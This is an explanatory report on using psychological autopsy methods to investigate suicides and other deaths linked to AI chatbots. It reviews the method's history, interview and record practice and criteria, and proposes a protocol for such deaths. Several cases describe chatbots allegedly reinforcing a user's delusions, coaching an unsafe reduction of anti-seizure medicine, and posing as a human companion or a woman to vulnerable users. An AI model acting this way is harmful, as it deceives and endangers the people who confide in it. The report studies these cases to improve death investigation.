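# Investigating deaths linked to chatbots with psychological autopsy methods

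## The deaths, and what a psychological autopsy is

Since 2023, families, coroners, police and courts have linked a growing number of deaths to conversations with AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most of these deaths are suicides. Some are killings followed by suicide, as when Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after conversations that had allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. Others are drug overdoses, or deaths from accidents or medical decisions that followed a chatbot's advice or encouragement. The psychological autopsy is an established method for investigating deaths that are hard to explain. It is a structured reconstruction of a dead person's life, state of mind and circumstances, based on records and interviews with people who knew them. The method dates from the 1950s, long before those records could include months of conversations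 with a chatbot.

Five cases give an idea of the range, and of how differently the evidence stands in each.

- In Belgium in March 2023, a man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of exchanges with a chatbot named Eliza. The link rests on his widow's account and on the conversations she showed to the press.
- In New Jersey in March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76 and had begun to have spells of confusion, died after a fall on his way to a train. By press accounts he was going to meet a woman who was in fact a Meta chatbot.
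- In England in May 2025, a teenager named Luca Walker died. The coroner's court in Winchester recorded suicide, according to Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, and heard from police that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life in the night before he died.
- In the United States, also in May 2025, a 19-year-old man died of an overdose. Chat records show him asking ChatGPT about the drugs he was taking that night.
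- In Seattle in February 2026, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died after cutting down her anti-seizure medicine. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for doing so, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (2026).

The official conclusion of suicide in Walker's case describes how he died, but does not establish what part, if any, ChatGPT played. Much of what the public knows about the other cases comes from relatives, lawsuits and journalists, which is a reason for caution. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news coverage, warns that news descriptions of people's dependence on chatbots are media narratives, not validated measurements.

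### How a coroner came to ask psychologists for help

In 1958 Theodore Curphey, the chief medical examiner-coroner of Los Angeles County, could not classify a number of drug deaths. Toxicologists and lay investigators had been unable to establish whether these people had meant to die. Curphey invited Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow, the psychologists who directed the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, to study the cases with him. In *The Psychological Autopsy*, a chapter from the 1970s, Shneidman traces the method to that invitation and says he named it. Robert Litman, who founded the Center with them, helped develop the method, according to Thomas Curwen's profile of Shneidman.

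Curphey did not know the manner of death. The manner, which Shneidman calls the mode, is the official class into which a death falls: natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. It is distinct from the medical cause, such as a disease or a poisoning, and one cause can go with several manners. A death is equivocal when the physical evidence leaves its manner uncertain. Shneidman cites an estimate that between 5 and 20 percent of the deaths that need certifying are equivocal, with the doubt usually lying between accident and suicide. Resolving that doubt depends on establishing what the dead person intended, and Curphey thought that neither pathologists nor lay investigators had enough training in human behaviour to do this. Shneidman therefore describes the psychological autopsy as "a thorough retrospective investigation of the intention of the decedent".

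The work is mostly conversation. A member of the team visits an informant, who may be a spouse, parent, friend, doctor or colleague, asks what the person who died was like, and listens for upsets and changes in the period before the death. Some informants also bring out diaries and letters. On one visit, a widow showed Shneidman her husband's suicide note, which she had hidden from the police. The note did much to settle that case, which suggests how much can depend on what one informant chooses to disclose. The team then estimates what the person intended and takes its results to the coroner, who remains responsible for the finding.

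Marilyn Monroe's death in 1962 brought the procedure national attention, Curwen writes. The Los Angeles office later also used it when relatives protested against a ruling of suicide, as Botello, Noguchi and colleagues (2013) recount in *Evolution of the Psychological Autopsy*. This meant that the relatives who served as informants had a stake in the answer, as does a family suing a chatbot company. Having a stake doesn't make a family wrong, but an investigator has to bear it in mind.

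### From classifying deaths to explaining them

Another line of work started with undisputed suicides. Eli Robins and George Murphy, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, studied 134 suicides in the city and county between May 1956 and May 1957. They asked relatives, physicians, landladies and co-workers a few hundred set questions, and waited at least six weeks after each death before approaching family and friends. They presented the work in 1958, just after two other speakers at the same meeting had said that suicide was impossible to study because the people who did it were dead.

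The results suggested that this view was too pessimistic. Washington University's *The Question of Suicide* says that at least 90 percent of the dead had had a psychiatric illness, most often depression, followed by alcoholism. At least two-thirds had told someone that they were thinking of ending their lives. The second figure matters for chatbot deaths because interviewees can report only what they heard or saw. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died in 2025 aged 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

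Washington University credits Robins and Murphy with inventing the psychological autopsy. The deaths they studied came before Curphey's invitation, which supports the claim, although the name is Shneidman's. *Autopsy, Psychological*, an encyclopedia entry, instead gives priority to Gregory Zilboorg's investigation of 93 consecutive suicides by New York police officers between 1934 and 1940. The difference in purpose is more interesting than who came first. Curphey needed to classify a particular death, while Robins and Murphy had their classifications from the start and wanted to know what the people who died had in common.

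Later studies have been larger. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* (Chachamovich, Haggarty and colleagues, 2013) compares all 120 Inuit who died by suicide in that Canadian territory from 2003 to 2006 with 120 living people of the same sex and community and nearly the same age. The researchers held 498 interviews about these 240 people, combining open questions about each life with standard instruments for diagnosing mental illness, and then reviewed medical records. A coroner had already identified the suicides, so the interviewers did not have to determine the manner of death. They looked for risk factors, meaning illnesses, childhood experiences, traits and circumstances that are more common among people who die by suicide.

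### Manner, state of mind and contribution

An investigator of a death linked to a chatbot may be asked to determine the manner of death, the person's state of mind, or whether the chatbot contributed. Curphey and Shneidman developed the psychological autopsy to determine the manner of death, and researchers extended it to the person's state of mind and its history. Families and courts now want to know whether the chatbot contributed, which the method was not designed to determine.

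After an overdose, a laboratory can identify what the person took, but the manner of death may remain unclear. Shneidman imagines a woman found dead in her bed and asks whether she would "be surprised to know that she was dead". If so, the death was an accident; if she had planned it, it was suicide. To decide, an investigator has to learn about her habits, her tolerance of the drug, what else she had taken, and how she had been in the days before.

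Today there may also be a chat log, the stored record of a person's conversations with a chatbot, with times and technical data where these survive. A log can help show whether a death was an accident or a suicide. The 19-year-old American asked ChatGPT on his last night about relieving nausea, which suggests he expected to feel better in the morning. But a log doesn't always settle the question. Someone who asks whether a drug is dangerous may want to avoid the danger or may be seeking it, and could type the same words either way. Investigators need to ask whether the chatbot gave false reassurance about a risk if the death was an accident, or whether it encouraged a wish to die or kept the person away from help if it was a suicide.

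In England and Wales, a doubtful death goes to an inquest, a coroner's public fact-finding hearing into who died and when, where and how. It does not decide civil or criminal liability, and it can end without an answer. Charlotte Leader, a 23-year-old from Bolton, is thought to have died in the summer of 2024. A pathologist could not determine the cause, and the coroner recorded an open conclusion rather than suicide, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*. The last recorded activity on her phone was a set of messages to ChatGPT asking for help. Police said she had no other contacts, and they reported no clear evidence that she had meant to die.

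Even when the manner of death is settled, the person's state of mind remains uncertain. In 1971 and 1972 the coroner's office in Marin County, California, classified each death as usual and also rated the person's own part in bringing it about. Shneidman reports that, of 176 accidental deaths, the office rated two as showing high intent to die, 77 medium and 40 low, and judged that the person had played no part in the other 57. The ratings include guesses about unconscious motives, and many of them may be open to doubt, but they show that people who certify deaths saw very different states of mind in deaths they classified as accidents.

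Shneidman lists disregard of prescribed life-saving treatment among the signs of a partial or unconscious wish to die, but Wan's parents say she cut her medicine because ChatGPT had misled her about the risk. The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that doctors called the reduction unsafe, and that in 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages to the chatbot a week. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) adds that Wan had told ChatGPT she saw it "as a friend". If her parents are right, Shneidman would have counted as self-destructive an act that came from misplaced trust and not from a wish to die. And since she died of epilepsy, an official could reasonably class the death as natural without addressing her parents' complaint.

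Coroners have sometimes named an outside influence as well as the manner of death. An English coroner may give a conclusion in one word or as a narrative, which can include more detail. *Leo Barber*, a report published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary on a 16-year-old who died in 2023, records the one-word conclusion "suicide". At the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, who was 14, Senior Coroner Andrew Walker gave a narrative conclusion that named depression and "the negative effects of online content". *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), published by the family's lawyers, Leigh Day, reports that the inquest found social media posts had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. A coroner can therefore, in principle, find that an outside influence contributed to a death, but it is much harder to say what evidence would justify that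 finding for a chatbot.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his father, Charbel, is among the relatives suing OpenAI. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel says that ChatGPT led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count is good evidence of what the conversations covered, but it does not show who raised the subject or what Mathias would have come to believe without the chatbot. Researchers who read such logs closely can be more reserved than relatives. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of the language in conversations from several of the lawsuits, including the one brought by 16-year-old Adam Raine's parents, finds that ChatGPT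 presented itself as a caring companion with a body and feelings, but expressly leaves aside whether it caused the deaths.

One difficulty is the base rate, meaning how often something happens in a population whether or not the suspected cause has any effect. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that about 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people talks to a chatbot in a given month, and that the same is true of those who die by suicide. Then about 4,900 of those deaths would have followed recent chatbot use even if chatbots had never affected anyone's decision. A real effect could still go unnoticed among that many deaths, but a chat log from shortly before a death is, on its own, weak evidence that the conversation mattered.

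### Four views on what to rely on

Practitioners of the psychological autopsy trust a reconstruction that draws on several informants and checks their accounts against medical and other records. Critics reply that grief, hindsight, blame and ignorance distort accounts given after a suicide, so investigators should put little weight on them. Others would start with the chat log, because it records what the person and the chatbot wrote before anyone was trying to explain a death. Those who reason from base rates want a comparison with similar people who did not die, because even a complete history of one person cannot show how many living people have had the same conversations.

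## Reconstructing a death from interviews and records

Investigators use psychological autopsies partly because suicide has no single telltale sign. Depression is the most common diagnosis among people who die by suicide, but Chachamovich and colleagues point out that the vast majority of people with major depression never attempt it. Knoll (2008), a forensic psychiatrist, concludes that an investigator should not base an opinion on any one risk factor. The investigator has to find out what raised and lowered the person's risk near the time of death, and weigh all of it together. Knoll also describes a theory that suicide results when stressful circumstances meet a standing vulnerability, such as a tendency to act on impulse. Medical files may contain little about how someone reacted to earlier setbacks, so investigators depend on relatives and friends for this information.

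This advice is hard to follow when there is a chat log, because the log is so vivid. Miers (2026), in *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, argues that coverage of the lawsuits focuses on the exchanges with the chatbot and neglects the warning signs that came before them. Adam Raine, for example, reportedly sought help before he turned to ChatGPT. ChatGPT may still have made a difference to him, since people already at risk may be the ones a bad answer harms. But an investigator who began with Raine's first message to ChatGPT could not judge how much had already gone wrong.

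Jacobs and Klein-Benheim (1995), in another article titled *The Psychological Autopsy*, describe a product lawsuit that relied mainly on the life history. A 39-year-old man received a severe electric shock from a newly bought drill, was hospitalized in a coma, and died by suicide about five weeks after the accident. By all accounts he had been vigorous and healthy, with no psychiatric history. After the shock he was forgetful, disoriented and tired, and had lost interest in his usual activities. The psychological autopsy traced a continuous chain from the shock to depression to suicide. In another of their cases, a bank's chief executive died while the bank was in trouble, which led to a claim that his job was responsible. The psychological autopsy found no mental disorder and attributed the death to a vulnerability in his personality, namely a self-image that could not withstand failure.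 The judge dismissed the claim.

The drill case is more convincing because the shock had a date and a hospital record, and witnesses could describe the man before and after it. The banker's case leaves more to interpretation, and another psychiatrist might have concluded from the same history that his job had broken him. Deaths linked to chatbots will often look more like the banker's, since people tend to start using a chatbot gradually, sometimes while they are already becoming ill.

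### Finding cases and approaching families

A psychological autopsy of a single death begins when a coroner, lawyer or insurer asks for one, while a study begins with a list of deaths, and it matters a great deal who compiled that list. The Nunavut coroner's list was based on physical autopsies, medical records and inquiries with the police. In *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex*, Sanz-Gómez, Vera-Varela and colleagues (2025) took their cases from the forensic institute in Seville and invited every family they could. A high proportion of the relatives they reached, 72.8 percent, took part. But many families could not be reached, and the suicides they registered made up only a third of those in the area during the study period.

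Selection bias is an especially serious problem in studying deaths linked to chatbots, because the publicly known cases come largely from families who found something alarming on a phone or computer and then went to a lawyer or a journalist. Researchers who recruited only those families would learn nothing about deaths in which nobody noticed the person's chatbot use, or in which relatives noticed and thought it harmless. Taking consecutive deaths from a coroner's list would avoid this, but it would require many interviews about deaths in which the chatbot turns out not to matter.

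Chachamovich and colleagues warn that holding the first interview too early can set off an intense emotional reaction, while holding it too late lets memories fade or change. For research, Knoll gives a recommended interval of two to six months after the death, and timing within that range does not appear to affect the quality of the information. Some studies have waited longer. Interviews in Seville took place 3 to 18 months after the death. *Psychiatric and Psychosocial Factors of Suicide Decedents and Survivor of Suicide Loss*, a study from the South Korean city of Incheon, allowed anything from three months to three years. The Nunavut team waited at least a year, and the average gap between the death and the interviews was more than three years. Waiting that long would be risky in a chatbot death, because the product may have changed and the company may no longer hold the data. Investigators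 can, however, try to secure the records in the first days and interview the family later.

The best way to contact relatives is less settled. In a review subtitled *Solving the Mysteries of Death*, Scott, Swartz and Warburton (2006) describe one researcher who telephoned first, then sent a letter, and had fewer refusals. Another wrote first, then telephoned, and persuaded 77 percent of those he approached to take part. They also advise investigators to write "your son" rather than "the deceased" in letters, to avoid birthdays and the anniversary of the death, and to raise the death early in the interview, because waiting for the subject makes people more anxious. Some relatives do not accept that the death was a suicide and prefer the words "sudden death".

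The Nunavut study gives the fullest account of how to do this decently in small communities where a suicide affects everyone. The researchers sought consent from the territorial government and Inuit organisations as well as from each informant. Before visiting a community, they telephoned the nurse in charge to ask about recent deaths and local events, and they avoided some potential informants on the nurse's advice. Informants could speak English or Inuktitut, with an interpreter of their own choosing. The interviews were held in private, which took some planning because many households were crowded. Informants received 100 Canadian dollars, which they could give to charity. Interviews lasted about two hours, and the interviewer asked several times whether the informant wished to continue. The closest relative signed a separate consent form for the dead person's medical records.

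No family refused outright, and only one of the 498 interviews ended early because of distress. Many relatives thanked the interviewers and said they had received little attention since the death. Relatives generally liked talking to outsiders who knew nobody in the community. These results are encouraging, but the nurses had screened out some of the people most likely to find an interview painful, and the researchers did not measure anyone's reaction with a standard instrument.

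*Psychological autopsies*, a study of religious and spiritual factors in suicide, took less care with its interviews. Police were present at 27 of the 60, and interviews typically lasted 45 to 50 minutes. A parent is unlikely to speak freely about drugs or violence at home in that setting.

An interview may comfort a relative, but that is not its purpose. For *Guiding principles for the implementation of a standardized psychological autopsy*, Balt, Heesen and colleagues (2023) interviewed a Dutch mother who had lost a child to suicide and had taken part in a psychological autopsy. She said that it helps to tell the story to someone who listens, but that this does not mean the researchers will get useful information. A specialist in support after suicide told them that the procedure cannot replace such support. An investigating team therefore needs clinicians who can respond to distress, and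 somewhere to refer people who need more help. The interviewers may also need support.

### Informants, the life chart and diagnosis

A parent or partner can usually say most about the dead person's childhood and character, while a sibling or friend may know about drug use or troubled relationships that the parents never heard of. In Nunavut, the researchers held an average of 2.3 interviews per death and let the interviewer decide when they had enough. They spoke to friends 66 times, mothers 57 times, siblings 46 times and partners 41 times. *Suicide warning signs that are challenging to recognize*, a South Korean study of 36 adolescents, relied on parents alone. Interviewing only parents would be a poor choice when a teenager had confided in a chatbot and kept it from the family.

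Researchers also differ on whether to interview informants together. In Seville, up to seven relatives attended, one or two of them usually took the lead, and the group settled any discrepancies. The interviewers for *Completed Suicide With Violent and Non-violent Methods by the Elderly*, a study in rural China, saw two informants at the same time in different places, so that neither could influence the other and a family would find it harder to conceal anything. One informant was usually a relative who had lived with the dead person, and the other was a friend, neighbour or distant relative. Relatives interviewed together may help one another remember, but they produce a single account instead of separate ones. If a death may lead to a lawsuit, separate interviews are better, because agreement between two people is stronger evidence when they have not conferred.

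Shneidman listed 14 areas to cover in the open part of the interview. They include the details of the death, the person's history and family history, character, usual reaction to stress, recent upsets, relationships, use of alcohol and drugs, and changes in habits before the death. Another area, which is easy to neglect, is what Shneidman called the "lifeside", meaning the person's successes, plans and upswings in mood. An investigator who asks only about trouble may make the death look more inevitable than it was.

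Investigators then arrange the answers on a life chart, a timeline from birth to death that shows moves, losses, illnesses, treatment and good periods. The chart helps informants date an uncertain memory by how long before or after a known event it happened. It also shows the order of events, which investigators need to know before blaming one event for another. In *The Role of Adolescence in Development Paths Toward Suicide*, investigators interviewed each informant two or three times, for two to three hours on average, and asked about adverse events throughout the person's life. They compared the answers with hospital and coroner's files, and with diaries and appointment books where these existed.

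For diagnosis, most studies adapt the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), a set of questions based on the American manual of mental disorders. Clinicians normally ask the patient these questions, but in a psychological autopsy an informant answers for the person who died, describing what that person did, said and seemed to feel. The Nunavut team worried that this might not work across cultures, but informants recognised the symptoms even when they explained them differently. In two interviews, relatives attributed the voices a person heard to the revenge of an animal spirit that a hunter had mistreated. They still saw hearing voices as unhealthy and could say when it began, and the medical records matched their accounts.

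To test the adapted interviews, the Nunavut team questioned 30 living people from the comparison group directly and compared the results with what their relatives and friends had said. They measured agreement by the kappa coefficient, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two sources agree in 90 percent of cases and chance alone would produce 50 percent, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement was highest for mood disorders (0.84), followed by personality disorders (0.83) and schizophrenia (0.79), and much lower for substance abuse (0.57). These are good figures for the diagnoses that matter most in suicide. But the people being diagnosed were alive, so grief and hindsight after a suicide could not have distorted their relatives'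 answers.

Some fixed questions did not work in Nunavut. A standard impulsiveness questionnaire includes questions about whether the person often changes jobs or moves house. Nunavut has so few jobs and homes that the answers mean little, and someone with no job to leave would get the same score as someone who was content to stay in theirs. Existing questions may fail in a similar way when the person who died was a heavy chatbot user. An informant asked "did she have anyone to confide in?" could answer yes or no, depending on whether they counted ChatGPT.

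### Records and the consensus meeting

Investigators need records as well as interviews because the people they interview may forget details or leave them out to be tactful. Knoll's 2008 list of records covers medical and psychiatric files, police reports, autopsy findings and the person's own writings, including e-mails and internet correspondence. Scott, Swartz and Warburton add school and employment records and computer hard drives. A chat log therefore fits an existing category of evidence.

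Records sometimes correct what informants say. In Nunavut, relatives spoke openly about alcohol and drugs but often understated how much the person had used, while medical records made the abuse clear. Friends can also correct the records when they saw a problem that the person never told a doctor about. Knoll estimates that a comprehensive psychological autopsy takes 20 to 50 hours or longer, and much of that time must go into comparing sources that disagree.

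People who did not conduct the interviews should review the result at the end. The Nunavut interviewers wrote a narrative of each life and sent it to a coordinating centre with the records and completed questionnaires. Staff there worked with the interviewer to resolve inconsistencies, then removed the circumstances of death and put every verb into the past tense, so that a reader could not easily tell a person who had died from a living member of the comparison group. A panel of a psychiatrist, a clinical psychologist and a senior research coordinator checked each diagnosis against the evidence. In one case the interviewer had diagnosed an adjustment disorder, a reaction to a recent loss. The panel changed this to a major depressive episode because the person had also shown persistent suicidal thoughts, guilt and loss of pleasure.

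The panel usually reviewed 7 to 10 cases in a session of an hour and a half to two hours, or roughly 9 to 17 minutes per case. That may be enough time to confirm a diagnosis from a well-prepared summary, but it would be far too little to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a death. The panel had no criteria for that judgement, and nobody asked it to make one.

### Criteria for calling a death a suicide

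Criteria do exist for the manner of death. In *Operational Criteria for the Determination of Suicide*, Rosenberg, Davidson and colleagues (1988) published a list that coroners, medical examiners, statisticians and public health officials had agreed on. Until then, American death certifiers had no explicit criteria, and some would not record a suicide without a note, although only about a third of people who die by suicide leave one. The group defined suicide as "death arising from an act inflicted upon oneself with intent to kill oneself" and broke the definition into 22 items.

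CDC's *Operational Criteria for Determining Suicide*, a summary from the US Centers for Disease Control, reduces the list to two requirements:

- There is evidence that the person inflicted the death. This may come from the autopsy, toxicology, the police investigation, psychological evidence, or statements by witnesses or the person who died.
- There is evidence that the person intended or wished to die, and understood the probable consequences of the act. The evidence may be explicit, such as a statement of intent. It may also be indirect, such as a farewell, an expression of hopelessness, unexpected preparations for death, inquiries about means, an earlier attempt or threat, a serious loss, or depression.

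Certifiers find intent much harder to establish than the other criterion. The CDC summary warns them that "absence of evidence of intent is not evidence of absence of intent", since a certifier may have found no evidence of a wish to die only because they didn't look for it.

Jobes, Casey and colleagues (1991), in *Empirical Criteria for the Determination of Suicide Manner of Death*, combined the 22 items with 33 others to find out which best separate suicides from accidents. They asked 70 medical examiners to complete the resulting checklist for recent deaths, 69 of them suicides and 57 accidents. They used half of the cases to choose the best 16 items and the other half to test them. The short list identified all the suicides and 83 percent of the accidents. But the examiners had already certified each death when they filled in the checklist, so the study shows that the items reproduce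 examiners' decisions without showing that those decisions were right.

Both lists bear on chatbot deaths, where a log may supply several kinds of evidence at once, including farewells and expressions of hopelessness that nobody else heard. But a log can also be misread. Under the 1988 criteria, asking about means counts towards intent, and a careless reader could apply this to the 19-year-old American who asked ChatGPT about the drugs he was taking, although he also asked how to relieve his nausea. Jobes and colleagues did not keep that item among their 16, which is a reason to give it little weight when it stands alone. The requirement that the person understood the consequences may not be met if a chatbot gave false reassurance about a risk and the person believed it. The death may then be an accident even though the person acted deliberately.

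### Attempts to standardise the method

The most notorious psychological autopsy in the United States went wrong because there were no agreed standards. After an explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989, the FBI concluded that a young sailor had caused it in a murder-suicide. His family objected. A House of Representatives committee arranged for 12 psychologists to review the work, and most of them criticised both the methods and the conclusion. According to Scott, Swartz and Warburton, the case led to a requirement that the armed forces standardise the procedure, and in 2002 the Department of Defense published a model curriculum, a report format and a system of peer review. The sailor could not answer the investigators' accusation, and a dead chatbot user could be blamed in the same way when a company's lawyers look for other explanations of the death.

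Court rules on expert testimony gave another reason to standardize the method. Some American states apply the Frye test, which requires an expert's technique to be generally accepted in its field. Federal courts and many other states apply the Daubert standard, which requires a judge to decide whether the testimony is relevant and reliable. A method that every practitioner carries out differently is hard to defend as reliable, so Snider, Hane and Berman (2006) proposed a standard protocol of lines of inquiry in *Standardizing the Psychological Autopsy*. Even a good protocol does not justify every conclusion. Knoll notes that courts are more likely to admit testimony that a person's history is consistent with suicide than a flat statement that the person did or did not die by suicide.

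Courts have nevertheless let experts testify about more than the manner of death. In *Jackson v. State*, a Florida case, Douglas Jacobs, the psychiatrist who wrote about the drill, testified that a mother's abusive treatment of her 17-year-old daughter had been a substantial contributing cause of the girl's suicide. An appeal court upheld the decision to let the jury hear this testimony, but left the jury to decide how reliable it was.

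Researchers have tried to improve the interviews. In *The next generation of psychological autopsy studies. Part I. Interview content* (2011), Conner, Beautrais and Brent discuss how to collect better data on mental disorders and life events, which almost every study covers. They also recommend covering neglected subjects such as personality, physical illness, medication and childhood maltreatment. In 2012 they discussed procedure, including how to choose informants, structure the interview, combine interviews with records, and select and train interviewers. In *Introducing the psychological autopsy methodology checklist*, Conner, Chapman and colleagues offer 16 items for judging the quality of studies that compare people who died with people who did not. Because the checklist is for judging research designs, it is of limited use to a coroner with one death to explain. South Korea has gone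 further towards a uniform service. Its national foundation for suicide prevention uses a common interview checklist, and a committee approves the principal interviewers after they complete a set course.

Balt and colleagues asked what it would take to do something similar in the Netherlands. They held 43 interviews with 47 people, including coroners, family doctors, psychiatrists, health inspectors, police staff and bereaved relatives. Most supported the idea but disagreed about its form. Twenty-three wanted a uniform procedure, and 18 suggested a modular interview with a fixed core and extra questions to suit the circumstances of the death. Some wanted to merge it with the reviews that hospitals already hold after a patient's suicide. Several clinicians opposed merging them because they feared that grieving relatives would use the process to assign blame, and because most people who die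 by suicide have not been in mental health care and would be missed.

The people interviewed agreed that one neutral organisation with no commercial motive should be responsible for the process. For chatbot deaths, that would exclude the AI companies, and by the same reasoning it should exclude law firms that are suing them. Many worried about cost. About 1,850 people die by suicide in the Netherlands each year. At Knoll's 20 to 50 hours a case, investigating all of these deaths would take 37,000 to 92,500 hours of skilled work a year. A country is more likely to pay for full investigations of a sample, or of deaths that meet agreed criteria.

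### What a chatbot death adds

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published protocol for a psychological autopsy of a death linked to a chatbot. The closest framework is for assessing living patients. In *Asking About AI*, Khazem and Rodulfo (2026) propose that clinicians assessing suicide risk ask about a patient's conversations with AI and record the answers. Their framework has five steps (inquire, clarify, assess, rate and engage), and they present it as a starting point for testing, not as a validated instrument. The additions below are inferences from established practice, and no study has tested them on deaths linked to chatbots.

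The Dutch idea of a modular interview suits the purpose, because investigators could keep an existing protocol and add a short set of questions about chatbots:

- Which products did the person use, and on which accounts and devices? A general assistant and a companion app with an invented character may have played very different parts, and someone may have used both.
- How much time did the person spend with them, and at what hours? Few relatives can count hours, but many can say whether a light was on at three in the morning.
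- What did the person use them for? Homework, medical advice, company and talk about suicide call for different follow-up questions. Examples are more useful than labels such as "addicted".
- Who knew about it? Sophie Rottenberg's family and therapist did not know what she was telling ChatGPT. The investigator should ask whether the person hid the chatbot in particular or was private about everything.
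- What changed, and when? The answer should cover when the use began, sudden increases, breaks and returns, and whatever the person gave up to make room for it.

The most important question is probably whether the chatbot use came before the decline. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on the safety of chatbots for mental health, argues that harm tends to develop over days or weeks and rarely has a single tipping point. It mentions compulsive use, disturbed sleep, withdrawal from people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot. Each of these could also be an early symptom of depression or psychosis that would have appeared without the chatbot. An investigator should therefore enter chatbot use on the same life chart as symptoms, losses and treatment. If sleep and friendships broke down months before the first conversation, the chatbot did not start the decline, though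 it may have made things worse. If the decline began after the use became heavy, there is more reason to suspect the chatbot, but the chart still can't rule out another cause, such as the end of a relationship.

Investigators should ask just as carefully about other influences, including friends, online forums, social media and medical care, and about any good the chatbot did, such as persuading the person to see a doctor. They should also note where each answer came from. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025), which analyses American death records, distinguishes between what relatives and friends reported and what investigators found by searching the person's devices. A mother's statement that her son talked to a chatbot all night is useful evidence, but it does not corroborate the chat log if she learned this from the log.

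### The order of the steps

That last danger is a reason to fix the order of the work in advance. A workable sequence would be:

1. Secure the chat logs and other perishable records, but do not yet show them to the interviewers.
2. Obtain the coroner's findings and the medical, police and school records.
3. Contact the family, arrange support, and ask each informant what he or she has already read of the logs, heard from lawyers or seen in the press.
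4. Interview the informants separately. Begin with open questions about the person's life, and come to chatbots late, among other possible influences.
5. Draw up the life chart from the interviews and records, and have a panel that does not know about the chatbot rate the person's illness, intent and other risks.
6. Add the logs to the chart, and interview the informants again about anything that does not fit.
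7. Have the panel rate the case a second time with all the evidence, and record any disagreement.

Interviewers ask about chatbots late in the first interview to avoid suggesting that one played a part in the death. Balt and colleagues report the concern that bereaved people may connect an event with the suicide simply because an interviewer's question implies a connection. An invitation to talk about "a death involving ChatGPT" implies one before the interview begins. In a South Korean study of adolescents, interviewers were given no prior information about the young person or the parents, and investigators of a chatbot death could do the same for the first interview.

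Withholding the chat logs from informants is stricter than how most studies handle documents. In the German study *The role of informal caregivers in suicide prevention for men*, interviewers asked relatives to read any available doctors' notes and farewell letters aloud during the interview. A letter of a page or two may prompt a useful memory, but months of chatbot conversation could replace a relative's own memories, so that the relative ends up describing the log. The rural Chinese practice of keeping informants apart follows the same reasoning, since another person's account could also affect what an informant remembers.

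An investigator cannot always insist on this. Parents often find the conversations themselves, on a phone they now own, and nobody should tell them not to read their child's last messages. The investigator can still ask the parents what they had noticed before they read the log, and look for someone who has not read it, perhaps a friend or teacher. The account will be weaker, and the investigator should acknowledge this in the final report.

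Hiding the chatbot from the panel follows the Nunavut practice of disguising the narratives, but it is harder. Staff would have to remove the chatbot from the history without also removing what the person confided to it, which may be the only evidence of suicidal thoughts. They could give the panel the person's own statements as private writing and hold back the chatbot's replies until the second rating. Comparing the two ratings would show how much the panel's judgement depended on knowing about the chatbot. If the ratings differed greatly, panel members would have to identify the exchanges that changed their judgement. In a case as famous as Adam Raine's, though, any competent panel would quickly recognise the story, and the investigators would have to do without a blind first rating.

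## Why some researchers distrust accounts gathered after a suicide

Interviewing people separately and hiding the chatbot from a panel can keep new errors out of a reconstruction, but neither step corrects what relatives and friends already misremember or fills in what they never knew. In *Psychological autopsy studies as diagnostic tools*, Hjelmeland, Dieserud and colleagues (2012) argue that these problems are serious enough that researchers should stop using psychological autopsies to diagnose mental illness. They challenge the well-known claim that about nine in ten people who die by suicide have a mental disorder. *Psychiatric diagnoses in 3275 suicides*, a pooled analysis of psychological autopsy studies from before 2003, puts the figure at 87.3 percent.

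### Diagnosing someone who has died

The American manual of mental disorders lists nine symptoms of major depression. A diagnosis requires at least five of them over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Someone who lives with the patient may notice weight loss or slowed movements, but feeling worthless and thinking about death are inner states. If an interviewer asks a mother whether her son felt worthless nearly every day, she can only describe how he seemed when she was with him. Hjelmeland and colleagues argue that informants cannot reliably answer most of the questions on which a diagnosis depends, and that the diagnosis therefore amounts to guesswork.

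Adding a second expert doesn't solve this problem. For *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers*, Freuchen, Kjelsberg and colleagues (2012) interviewed the parents of young Norwegians who had died by suicide or in accidents. A second psychiatrist assessed a fifth of the interviews and agreed closely with the first about the diagnoses (kappa = 0.82). But both psychiatrists relied on the same parents' answers, and they could have agreed just as well if the parents had been wrong. The researchers also accepted that parents could not answer the standard question about suicidal thoughts, so they asked whether the child had taken an interest in suicide or talked about it. That is easier for a parent to know, but it is not the same as whether the child had suicidal thoughts.

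Defenders of the method can reply that clinicians often rely on what other people have seen. Under the manual, observations by others count as evidence of low mood, loss of interest and poor concentration. Critics can also plausibly claim only so much error. If only half of the people in the pooled studies had a disorder, interviewers would have had to diagnose about three-quarters of the others as well to arrive at 87.3 percent, even if they detected every real case (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.87).

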